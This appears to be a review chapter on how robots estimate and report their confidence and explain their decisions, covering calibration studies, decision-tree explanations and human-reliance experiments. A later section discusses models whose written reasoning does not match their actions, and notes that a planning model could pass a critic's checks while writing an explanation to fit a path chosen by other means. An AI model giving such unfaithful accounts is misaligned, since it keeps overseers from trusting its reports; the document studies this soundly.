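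### Confidence in a verdict and confidence in a task

The scout's "78% confident" is about one building, but most research on robot self-assessment deals with the probability that a robot will complete a whole task to some standard, such as reaching its charger before a deadline.

A robot's confidence in a single verdict can differ greatly from its confidence in the whole task. If a scout is 95% sure of each of eight verdicts and its errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%. A team can also complete a mission despite a wrong verdict if it has time to recover, as some did in the 2016 experiment. Confidence in the task therefore helps a person decide whether to send the robot, but is little help in deciding whether to wear protective gear at the next door.

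### Simulating the task in advance

One way for a robot to estimate its chances is to rehearse the task on its own model of the world. This is the core of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework developed mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) presents an early version, and Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give a much fuller one. The framework divides confidence into five factors:

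- expected outcome: whether the likely results are good enough
- solver quality: whether the robot's planning program is good enough for this task
- model and data validity: whether the robot's model matches the world
- alignment with user intent: whether the robot has the right goal
- past experience: how similar tasks have gone

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out the expected outcome and solver quality factors in detail, and the model validity factor in part. The last two factors are still largely proposals.

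To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates the task many times using its actual plan and records the total reward from each run. An evaluator sets a threshold for an acceptable reward. The robot then calculates U, the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold (a run that falls short counts as zero), and L, the average shortfall, calculated in the same way. In its simplest form the score is

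(U − L) ÷ (U + L)

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the threshold.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, applied this to a simulated robot crossing a grid with craters and debris. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater and 1 for each move. It simulated each task 100 times with a threshold of zero, then converted the score into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". A participant might read that the robot "has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

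The label depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as the chance of success, although it sounds like a statement about the chance alone. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a robot has an even chance of ending 25 points above the threshold or 5 below it. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67, which counts as "good" on Conlon and colleagues' scale even though the robot falls short half the time. A robot on the grid with a 70% chance of finishing at 70 points and a 30% chance of finishing at −115 is more reliable, but it scores only 0.17, or "fair".

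A score of this kind can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense, because it isn't a probability. If the robot counts only how many runs meet the threshold, not by how much, U becomes the probability of success, p, and L becomes 1 − p. The score is then 2p − 1, so a score of 0.6 means an 80% chance of success. Researchers can compare this version of the score with actual outcomes, and Israelsen and colleagues cite studies that did so using the Brier score.

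Solver quality concerns how good the robot's plan is. Planning programs usually have to take shortcuts, and a bad plan can make an easy task look impossible. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, the outcome score fell to −1 because the planner had not finished, although a finished plan did much better on the same road network.

The method compares the robot's planner with a slower, more thorough one that it can't run in the field:

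1. Before deployment, designers run the thorough planner on many sample tasks and record the rewards.
2. They train a model to predict, from the features of a new task, the average and spread of the rewards that the thorough planner would earn.
3. Before a new task, the robot simulates its own plan and measures how far its rewards differ from that prediction, and in which direction.
4. It converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that its planner is as good as the thorough one.

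Israelsen and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery truck that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. On a road network with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about equally well. On a network with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a planner that looked 25 ahead, and their scores fell accordingly. The method can therefore show that a robot that did well on a small network can't plan well enough for a larger one.

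Neither calculation can detect a silent fault, since both assume the robot's model is correct. A scout robot with a dead camera would simulate its missions with a working camera and predict success. A more thorough planner would also assume that the camera works, so solver quality would look fine too. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the data behind a self-assessment come largely from the robot's own model of the task.

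The model validity factor is meant to catch this. In its partial version, the robot calculates how improbable recent events are according to its model, and repeats the outcome assessment when they become too improbable. This should work for a sudden, obvious change, but it would be slower to catch a dead camera, because each reading looks ordinary on its own. If the robot repeats its simulations without correcting the model, it will get much the same wrong answer.

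### Checking assumptions against past cases

Assumption-alignment tracking looks for signs that the robot's model is wrong, then predicts success from what happened when similar signs appeared before, so it doesn't require the model to be right. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and tests it on three robots, two simulated and one real.

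The designers first list the assumptions built into the robot's algorithms. For a simulated robot that had to drive to its charger, these included a camera with little noise or distortion, obstacles that stay still and wheels that move the robot in a straight line. The designers then write a small program, called a checker, for each assumption. They also write a few progress checkers, which track measures such as average speed and the share of the distance covered.

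During the task the robot does the following:

1. It runs all the checkers and collects their results into one list of numbers.
2. It finds the moments in past runs whose lists are most similar.
3. For each of these, it looks up how long the rest of that run took compared with the plan.
4. It applies each ratio to its present plan to predict a finishing time.
5. It adds up the weights of the past cases that predict a finish before the deadline, giving closer matches more weight. The total is its probability of success.

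Suppose a robot has used 40 seconds of a 220-second limit and has 100 seconds of planned work left. The five closest past cases, equally weighted, took 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 times as long as planned. Applying those ratios to the remaining work gives total times of 140, 160, 190, 240 and 340 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the robot's confidence is 60%.

Cao and colleagues gathered past cases for the charger robot in two mazes and tested it in two others, varying the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. In each of the four mazes, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The real robot was an arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. In 20 of its 30 practice runs and 20 of its 30 test runs, the researchers adjusted the camera, for instance its brightness or colour. By halfway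 through the allotted time, the predictions separated successes from failures well in all three settings. This happened much earlier for the charger robot and the arm, because an overhead camera let them check the whole scene at once.

The tests also included faults that began partway through. When the charger robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, the checkers detected the noise and the predicted chance of success fell immediately. A prediction based on progress alone took a long time to fall, because the robot had been doing well until then. For sensor faults that the designers have foreseen, the method lowers the robot's confidence because the camera is bad, without needing another sensor to disagree, which the scout's confidence report can't do.

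The robot's predictions were poor when the fault was worse than any in the past cases. The training runs included wheels that drifted by up to 2 units on the researchers' scale. In one test, the researchers set the drift to about 4.5, and the robot drove in circles whenever it tried to go straight. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot kept predicting success for a considerable time. This was probably because it could only look up the nearest past cases, which were milder faults from which robots had recovered.

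A fault can also go undetected because a checker is missing or defective. For the first minute of one test, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected moving objects didn't work properly, and nothing similar had happened in the past cases, so the assumption checkers predicted success. The progress checkers gave a correct warning within 30 to 40 seconds because the arm wasn't making progress. Progress checks are useful in a task like this, where failure causes delay, but they may not catch a scout robot's dead camera before someone is shot, because the robot can keep making good progress without it.

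Some assumptions had no checker. The researchers didn't check that the charger robot's camera was in the expected position, or that the arm's camera was properly calibrated, which they considered too hard to detect during a run. A scout's checkers might detect a frozen or dark image, but they would probably miss the software's failure to recognise a gun in a clear, current picture.

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can list every assumption behind a complicated robot, or know in advance which ones will matter. A robot may also succeed when an assumption is violated, or fail when all of them hold. Cao and colleagues partly agree. Their checkers for the charger robot took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the algorithms that drove it. But they found that checking only the sensors predicted success nearly as well in that task and took much less work.

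Simulation can assess a task the robot has never tried, but only if the model is right. Assumption tracking can work even with a wrong model if someone has recorded what happens when the model is wrong in that way.

### A second model to correct the prediction

Good discrimination didn't guarantee good calibration in the tests of assumption tracking. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich found that the charger robot's confidence figure was off by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the arm's by 24.4.

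They therefore added a second model that estimates whether the original prediction, success or failure, is correct. It uses four pieces of information:

- how far the present checker results are from the nearest past cases
- how probable the original method considers its own prediction
- how much of the predicted total time has passed
- how much of the task is complete

If the original method predicts failure and the second model gives that prediction a 90% chance of being correct, the robot has about a 10% chance of success.

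| | Charger robot: ECE | Charger robot: AUC | Arm: ECE | Arm: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 9.2 points | 0.916 | 24.4 points | 0.774 |
| Original method with more past cases | 3.9 points | 0.985 | 17.1 points | 0.886 |
| With the second model | 0.7 points | 0.939 | 2.6 points | 0.948 |

The second model nearly removed the calibration error, but so did much simpler corrections. Platt scaling also cut the charger robot's error to 0.7 points and substantially reduced the arm's. The argument for adding the second model therefore depends on better discrimination, but the AUCs in the table measure different things. The first two rows show how well the confidence figure separates successful runs from failed ones, while the last row shows how well the second model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 doesn't show that the arm became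 that much better at predicting failure.

The arm's data also contain fewer independent samples than the total of 13,844 moments suggests. These moments apparently come from about 60 runs, and moments from the same run resemble each other. If some runs contributed to both the training and the test data, the results would make the method look better than it is.

Including the distance to past cases should help in unfamiliar conditions, because the second model can learn that predictions far from any past case are often wrong. For the arm, adding this distance raised the AUC from 0.912 to 0.948 but also raised the calibration error from 1.6 to 2.6 points. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich don't report a test with a fault as extreme as the badly drifting wheel. Their second model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it treats any distance beyond the largest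 in its training data about the same as that largest distance. It might therefore give predictions in a very unfamiliar situation no less confidence than those in a fairly unfamiliar one.

### Robots run by large learned models

Many newer robots have no hand-built model of the world or list of assumptions that anyone could check. In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, an early attempt to give such robots usable confidence. It let robots that plan with a language model ask a person for help when an instruction was ambiguous. The method used past cases to set when the robot should ask, so that it would complete a chosen share of tasks. That guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the past ones.

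KnowNo's planner chose between steps described in words, whereas a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Zollo and Zemel describe their study as the first on the calibration of these models. It covers OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA.

Zollo and Zemel compute a robot's confidence from the outputs of the model that controls it. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven numbers, which control things such as wrist rotation and gripper opening. For each number, the model assigns a probability to every possible value and picks the most probable. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen values and treat the result as the robot's chance of completing the task.

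The confidence figure is a stand-in for the chance of success, because the model learned the probabilities behind it by predicting the next movement rather than success. These probabilities should still be related to success, since in a familiar situation the model will usually give its next movement a high probability and the robot will usually succeed. But the model can also give a high probability to a movement in a task the robot has already ruined.

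Zollo and Zemel tested the confidence figure on simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran 500 trials for each of the 22 combinations of model and task set. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, confidence before the first movement tended to be better calibrated where the model succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because UniVLA and NORA represent movements as compressed codes, which may be less closely related to success.

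Calibration also changed during the task. In all of the first six combinations tracked, it improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. By halfway, the model had more information about the scene. Near the end, unsuccessful trials had often already failed, but the model could still report high confidence in its next movement.

Averaging all the confidence figures since the start of a trial made it easier to tell failed trials from successful ones, but generally made calibration worse. Near the end of OpenVLA's trials, even the lowest averages were still high, yet almost none of the trials with those averages succeeded. A supervisor who knew this could use a relatively low average as a warning, but shouldn't read it as a probability of success.

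Zollo and Zemel also tried two corrections. In one, another AI model reworded the instruction in 20 ways, for example by replacing "pick up" with "lift" or "grasp", and they averaged the robot's confidence over all 20 versions. The robot still acted on the original wording. Averaging reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, which suggests that part of the original figure reflected the choice of words rather than the difficulty of the task.

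The other correction applied Platt scaling separately to each of the seven numbers. Calibration error differed between them by up to a factor of two, perhaps because the training examples nearly always included opening or closing the gripper but rarely a large turn of the wrist. Separate curves did better than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

Zollo and Zemel illustrated how a robot might use the figure with attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule was to stop if the robot was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over in one trial, but it would also have interrupted a grasp that went on to succeed in another. These examples don't show how often the rule would help.

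### Stated confidence and degraded images

Zollo and Zemel explain why two ways of measuring a language model's confidence are hard to use with robots. The first is to ask the model how sure it is. Current vision-language-action models lack the flexible text interface of language models, so they can't be expected to answer. The second is to have the model answer the same question several times and check how well the answers agree. A robot can't carry out a physical task many times to compare the results, and it needs to give its warning before the attempt is over.

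A designer could attach a separate language model to state the robot's confidence, but that figure would come from a different system than the one moving the arm. The two small image-interpreting models that Pathak and Krishna tested gave unvarying figures, which is discouraging, though larger models may do better. For now, the evidence is stronger for the figure computed from movement probabilities, at least for the kind of model that Zollo and Zemel tested. They did not test models that generate smooth movements without choosing from a fixed set of values, and those would need a different calculation.

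A more serious gap is the lack of evidence on how this figure changes when the camera degrades. Zollo and Zemel worked entirely in simulation, mostly on tasks like those in the models' training data, and they note that their simulations leave out sensor noise and hardware failures. A blurred or dark image might lower the model's confidence in its movements, which would be a useful warning, or it might equally leave confidence high in a wrong movement. Earlier research they cite on neural networks found that calibration suffers most when new data differ from the training data.

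Their corrections are unlikely to solve this. All 20 versions of an instruction go to the model with the same bad image, so averaging over them can't reveal that the image is bad. A Platt curve fitted to trials with a clean camera would apply the same adjustment when the lens was dirty. Researchers could repeat the 500 trials with blurred, darkened or frozen images and compare the calibration error and AUC with the originals. Zollo and Zemel suggest a similar test, with changed lighting and distracting objects, as future work.

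A separate monitor may catch such faults better than the model's own confidence does. Zollo and Zemel describe several recent designs. One from 2025 checks the internal activity of a vision-language-action model for signs of failure, and another learns what successful runs look like and needs no examples of failure. A 2026 system decides whether the robot should act, ask a question about the instruction or request help with the movement itself. The difference between the two requests matters to a person working with the robot, because rewording an instruction won't help if the lens is dirty.

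## Does a sensor report show why the robot decided as it did?

A sensor report shows only part of the reason. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the decision, and the scout's report lists the readings the scout used to update its belief. But the report leaves out how reliable each reading is, how much it counted and what drawbacks the robot was weighing. A robot can fill some of these gaps by reporting its decision rule. A language model can write a fuller explanation, but that explanation may bear little relation to how the robot made the decision.

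### What "no gunmen detected" leaves open

The scout's camera takes a picture, and image-recognition software classifies it. The software could return "no gunmen detected" for an empty room, a gunman behind a counter, a covered lens or a frozen picture of the previous building.

The robot could include its camera's miss rate in the report, using the sentence that the designers wrote but left out. A teammate could then judge how much reassurance to take when the camera detects nothing. The rate wouldn't reveal a silent fault, because the robot takes it from its own model of the camera and would report the same rate if the camera had stopped working.

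Reporting when the camera last passed a test would help with that. Suppose the camera has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of use and otherwise performs as in the earlier example, where 30% of buildings hold a gunman. If it passed a test an hour ago, a quiet reading leaves about a 5% chance of a gunman. If it has run for 24 hours since the test, there is a 21% chance that it has failed, and the same reading leaves about a 12% chance. The test has to cover the image-recognition software as well as the lens.

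### The same readings can lead to either verdict

In the earlier example, the camera detected nothing and the microphone picked up something suspicious, which left a 27% chance of a gunman. The robot declared whichever state was more probable, so it called the building safe. If it instead chose the verdict that loses less time on average, as in the earlier calculation of when to give a warning, its verdict would depend on two amounts of lost time that don't appear in the sensor report.

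| Delay from wearing gear | Delay from an injury | Robot warns if danger is above | Verdict on these readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 3 minutes | 22% | Dangerous |
| 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 33% | Safe |
| 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 10% | Dangerous |

If an injury causes a three-minute delay, the readings imply that going in without gear loses about 48 seconds on average, so the verdict changes from "dangerous" to "safe" once putting on the gear takes longer than that. The sensors, the readings and the robot's belief are the same in all three rows.

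A teammate who sees only the readings may misread the verdict. If the robot calls this building dangerous, they may conclude that it gave more weight to the microphone than the camera, when in fact it estimated that the building was probably safe but warned them because it treated putting on gear as little trouble. They also can't adjust the verdict if gear would be more or less trouble for them than the robot assumed, for example if they are in a great hurry or already wearing it.

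The robot could close this gap by saying, for example, "I put the risk at 27% and advise gear above 22%." This adds a confidence figure to the sensor report, and the threshold that makes the figure useful. The designers' sentence about the gear's drawback, "The protective gear will slow you down a little", gives no amount, so it would fit all three rows.

The weight of each reading does not depend on the costs. In this example, a quiet camera multiplies the odds of safety by 9.5 and a suspicious microphone divides them by 8, so the two nearly cancel. The robot could report that its camera slightly outweighed its microphone.

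### Leaving out a reading

A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the robot calls this building safe and reports only that its chemical sensor found no weapons and its camera found no gunmen. A teammate who doesn't know about the microphone would put the chance of a gunman at about 4%, based on the camera result alone, while the robot's own estimate is 27%.

A designer might cause this unintentionally by having the robot mention only the readings that support its verdict, to keep messages short. The robot would then leave out the contrary evidence at the buildings where a teammate most needs it.

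The simplest remedy is for the robot to report a fixed list of readings. Gurney and colleagues note that in the 2016 experiment, a robot that gave sensor readings always gave a participant the same number and types of reading. This is practical with three sensors but not with thirty. A robot with many sensors could instead report the strongest reading for its verdict and the strongest against it.

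The scout's three sensor sentences total about 34 words. Filling the gaps for the camera alone would more than double that.

| What the teammate can't tell | Possible addition | Words |
|---|---|---|
| How often the camera misses | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | 13 |
| Whether the camera still works | "My camera detected a test target 20 minutes ago." | 9 |
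| How much each reading counted | "My camera slightly outweighed my microphone." | 6 |
| How the robot weighed the costs | "I put the risk at 27% and advise gear above 22%." | 11 |
| Whether anything is missing | "These are all my sensors." | 5 |

The robot could give the miss rate, the threshold and the list of sensors once, at the start of a mission, because they stay the same throughout. Each message should include the estimated risk and how the robot weighed the readings, because these change from building to building.

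### A robot that reports its decision rule

In the 2022 experiment by Pynadath and colleagues, the scout learned its decision rule through model-free reinforcement learning. It learned from rewards and penalties which action to take, without a model of how the world works. It had no probability estimate for each building from which to compute a confidence figure, so its designers had to base its explanations on something else.

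They had the robot represent its decision rule, or policy, as a decision tree, a series of questions about the readings that ends in a verdict. An invented example has three steps:

1. If the chemical sensor detects chemicals, the verdict is "dangerous".
2. Otherwise, if the camera detects a gunman, the verdict is "dangerous".
3. Otherwise, the verdict is "safe".

The robot explains a verdict by reporting the path it took through the decision tree. At a building with chemicals, it reports only the chemical reading. Leaving out the camera is faithful because, with this tree, the camera could not have changed the verdict. At a building it calls safe, it reports that neither the chemical sensor nor the camera detected anything. A teammate who knows that the report covers the whole path can tell that the robot did not use the microphone reading.

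After an error, the robot compares the tree before and after its latest update and reports what it has learned. In the invented example, it might add a question about the microphone to the tree after missing a gunman. The update may be too small to change any verdict. Gurney and colleagues quote a message from such a case, in which the robot says that it misjudged the Unemployment Office and has updated its model, but would give the same recommendation for the same readings. The message is useful because a teammate then knows which verdict to override next time.

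The path is faithful only if the tree is the policy the robot uses. Designers often train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, warn that such a tree may be only an understandable approximation. If a fitted tree gave the same verdict as the network at 43 of 45 buildings, its path would lead to a verdict the network did not give at the other two. Even where the verdicts matched, the network might have reached them in a different way.

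Their own experiment used a tree that was the car's actual policy. They showed 231 people how a simulated self-driving car chose its moves on a highway, using a tree, one of two versions of a text, or a computer program. People predicted the car's next moves better with the tree, but rated text as more usable. The scout turns one path of its tree into sentences, which may make its report pleasant to read but harder to use for predicting other verdicts.

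### The study with 45 locations

Pynadath and colleagues compared three robots with the same ability. The first gave only its verdicts, the second also explained each decision, and the third explained its decisions and what it had learned. Each participant searched 45 locations with one of the robots. According to Gurney and colleagues, every robot made the same five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless, starting at the sixth building.

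People complied with the third robot significantly more often than with either of the other two, and they also made significantly more correct decisions with it. The increase in compliance seemed to come from people following its advice to leave the gear off.

This doesn't show that people became better at spotting the robot's mistakes. The robot was right at 40 of the 45 locations, so someone who always followed it would have made 89% correct decisions. Across all three groups, people averaged only about 29 correct decisions, or 65%. They therefore followed between about 61% and 74% of the robot's correct verdicts, depending on how many of the five wrong ones they also followed. Most of their errors came from rejecting correct verdicts, so a message that only made them more willing to follow the robot would have raised both measures.

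People who became more willing to go without gear would have done worse at the two locations where the robot made a deadly mistake, calling a dangerous building "safe", unless the explanations warned them. A breakdown by right and wrong verdicts, like the one for the 2016 experiment, would show whether they did worse.

None of the robots explained only what it had learned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that message from the effect of combining it with the decision path. The message also contains an admission of error, which can improve people's opinion of a robot, as it did in the puzzle experiment. The effect was modest. In the later analysis of 148 of these participants, the type of message accounted for about 4% of the variation in compliance after the first building.

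### Plausible reasons written afterwards

A robot with a complicated policy may have no readable tree. The robot's designers can use a separate program to explain what it did, but that program may not have access to the real reason.

In *Rationalization* (2018), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues proposed that an explanation of an agent's behaviour could be acceptable even if it doesn't reflect how the agent really decided. They pointed out that people often don't know why they acted and make up a plausible reason when asked, and that others accept such reasons as some insight into their minds. They defined AI rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way.

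They tested the idea on an agent that played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, and the researchers turned their remarks into rules for generating sentences. They then trained a neural network to produce a sentence from the agent's position, the layout of the map, the move and its result. The network's sentences matched the right rule 69 to 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. People found these explanations more satisfying than a bare statement of the move or a list of the agent's numerical values.

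The accuracy score measures whether a sentence suits the situation, so it would be the same for an agent that chose its moves for different reasons. Ehsan and colleagues recommended adding other explanations where accuracy matters more. A robot scout with a broken camera is such a case. A human scout who called a building safe might say "I looked around and saw nobody", and a network trained on such remarks would produce the same sentence for a robot that couldn't see.

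Newer systems use large language models, which are far more fluent, and some designers restrict them to the robot's own records. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a robot and a person inspect parts together, and the system stores facts about each session in a structured knowledge base. The language model can then base its explanation on true information, but someone must first choose which facts to extract. The researchers recorded the robot's actions and inspection images, but described each session only by the number of tasks, the time taken and the cost, so an explanation based on those facts couldn't reveal a bad image.

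Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, instead record what happens inside the policy, working with vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA. If a robot run by one of these models closes its gripper before reaching a bowl, an observer can't tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early.

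To find out, the researchers split the robot policy's internal activity into many separate features and named those that reliably matched a recorded fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot decided to close the gripper too early. A language model then writes a note using only a list of the features and when they were active. If the feature for a grasp never became active, it must write that the policy didn't represent a grasp, not that the robot failed to grasp the bowl.

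For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers matched the record, but its notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the errors came mainly from the record, which didn't cover every stage of the task. An explanation can therefore describe a robot's internal state accurately and still be wrong about what happened, as when a scout accurately reports a dead camera's reading.

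Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour by forcing one at a time to a high value while the robot ran in simulation. For 12 of OpenVLA's 14 movement features, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another model, π0.5, forcing the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%, so the feature influenced the arm, but in the opposite way to what its name suggests. They tested only features for decisions this way, so it is less certain that a feature such as "gripper near the bowl" influences what the robot does.

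### When a robot writes its reasons first

Some recent robots write out their reasoning before they move. This text could be a cause of the action, because the model uses it as input when choosing a movement. Researchers can test this by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They ran the same 100 simulated household tasks with different text in place of the model's own reasoning.

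| Text the model received before acting | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with the action reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

None of the differences was significant, although the data can't rule out effects of up to about 10 points. The text did influence the arm, but the changes didn't follow the text's meaning. Gripper commands differed from the original run in 22% of cases with gibberish and 19% with correct reasoning.

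In a larger set of runs, Karnik and colleagues compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and otherwise barely moved. A stated intention may still be faithful when the fingers barely move, since a robot may state that it will grasp a cup while its arm is still reaching for it. Opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the stated intention. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

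These results show a weakness in another test of faithfulness. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a robot act after only part of its reasoning and measures how much the action changes. A large change shows that the action depends on the omitted reasoning, but not that the meaning matters, because gibberish can change an action too.

The actions of Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model that Karnik and colleagues tested, did depend on the meaning of its written reasoning. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model generated reasoning for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. They also built a second model to correct Alpamayo's reasoning as it was generated. In 300 difficult simulated drives, this cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all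 888 drives, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

Other driving models seem to make little use of their own reasoning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning only slightly affected the quality of a model's driving plans, while removing information about the vehicle's state and route made them much worse. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Designers therefore have to test each model rather than assume that reasoning written before an action helped to cause it.

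Even where the text can change the action, a model's driving can improve without its reasoning improving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after further training that rewarded good driving. The trained model often followed a better path even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action.

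Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, a model that checks whether the scene description matches the image, whether the stated reason follows from the description, and whether the planned manoeuvre and path fit the reason. Using the critic's scores in training made the reasoning more consistent. But they acknowledge that a planning model could pass every check while choosing its path by some other process and writing an explanation to match.

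In a more direct test, the researchers edit the image instead of the text. If a car reports that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, they can remove the tree and see whether the car stays in its lane. Models trained with the critic responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model.

The original scout could run a test like this on its own verdict at every building, because it can recalculate its belief with any reading changed or removed. In the earlier example, the microphone had picked up suspicious talk but the camera had detected no danger, and ignoring the camera reversed the verdict. At such a building, the robot could add, "If my camera is broken, this building is probably dangerous." A teammate would then know which reading the verdict depends on, and which part to check before going in without gear.

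## How do confidence reports change reliance in other robot tasks?

People who share control of a robot let it do more of the driving when it reports high confidence and less when it reports low confidence. In an online experiment published in 2022, they tended to do this even when the robot's reports were random. A confidence report can therefore improve or worsen people's decisions, depending on how accurate it is.

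### Choosing who drives

Unlike the scout's teammate, who makes one choice at each building, someone supervising a moving robot has to decide how much of the task to hand over and can take control back at any point. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed studied this decision with 155 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the simulated robot that crosses a grid of craters and debris. They described the results in both the paper on trust and performance that introduced this robot and *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022). Their project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under a single experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

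Participants could see only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored. They could drive the robot with arrow buttons, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort the task. Entering a crater ended the task whoever was driving. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square only when the robot was driving itself, so participants could avoid this danger by taking over near debris.

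Each participant completed about eight tasks. In half of them the robot gave one of its five confidence labels before setting off, and in the other half it gave no report. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that followed its plan only half the time and otherwise moved at random.

The bonus scheme rewarded people for relying on the robot selectively. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if it failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Driving the full length of the grid by hand took at least 30 moves, which left them at most 2 points, the amount they kept by aborting. Letting the robot drive the whole way was therefore the better choice if its chance of success was above 40%, since 0.4 × 5 is 2.

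Conlon and colleagues measured how people divided the driving between themselves and a robot. They subtracted the participant's moves from the robot's and divided by the total, so a score of 1 means that the robot made every move and −1 means that the participant did. Scores were significantly lower after the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after it reported "good" or "very good" confidence, which means that participants made a larger share of the moves when reported confidence was low.

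People still let the robot drive part of the way after a bad report, and the researchers suggest studying whether this is a bias towards using automation. A simpler possible explanation is the bonus scheme, which let participants take over near the hazards and save 0.1 points a move by handing back control on clear ground.

Teams failed less often when the robot gave a report based on its own simulations than when it gave none. The researchers call this a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). Calculating V from their test statistic and the 904 tasks compared gives only about 0.15, which is small. People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the drop in failures may come from tasks they gave up. That can still be a good result, because an aborted task left 2 points and a failed one left none, and aborting a task with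 a real robot might save the machine.

The effect on trust was much smaller. People rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave these reports, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25, one-tailed). By a rough calculation, the differences were 0.11 and 0.05 standard deviations. Good driving raised the same ratings by 1.13 and 1.0 standard deviations. The analysis also appears to count each questionnaire once for every task it covered, which makes the sample look larger than it is. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* lists increased trust as a result, but these data support a very small increase at most.

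Confidence reports raised the military students' trust in the scout far more than they raised trust in the grid-task robot. The questionnaires may explain some of the difference. Conlon and colleagues asked about the robot's performance, but suspect that people rated its driving and ignored how well it predicted its chances of success, whereas the scout questionnaire included a statement about whether the robot knew its own limitations. The scout's teammates also depended more on the report because they had no other warning of danger, while participants in the grid task could watch the robot drive and see nearby hazards on a map.

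### When the report is wrong

For some participants, the grid robot picked one of the five labels at random, regardless of its real chances. The researchers did not tell these participants, who still tended to take over after low reports and hand over control after high ones.

This doesn't show that people never notice bad reports, because each participant saw only about four, too few even for someone keeping careful count. Suppose a robot always reports 90% confidence but succeeds only 60% of the time, and its user initially sees a 5% chance that it is overconfident in this way. A failure is four times as likely if the robot is overconfident as it would be if the 90% figure were right (40% against 10%), so each failure multiplies the odds of overconfidence by four, while each success cuts them by a third. The probability of overconfidence rises to only 27% after two failures in four tasks,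 and to about 54% after four failures in ten.

Because the experiment used random reports, it also can't show whether people would learn to correct for a robot that is always too confident or always too cautious. A user who finds out that a robot always reports 90% when it should report 60% can discount the figure and still get some use from it, but no such adjustment makes a random report useful.

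Underconfidence is harder to discover than overconfidence in a task like this one. If the robot reports "very bad" confidence and the participant drives the whole way, nobody finds out whether the robot would have managed. When the robot is overconfident, people let it try and then see it fail. The scout's teammates are better placed to catch both errors, because they enter every building whatever the scout reports.

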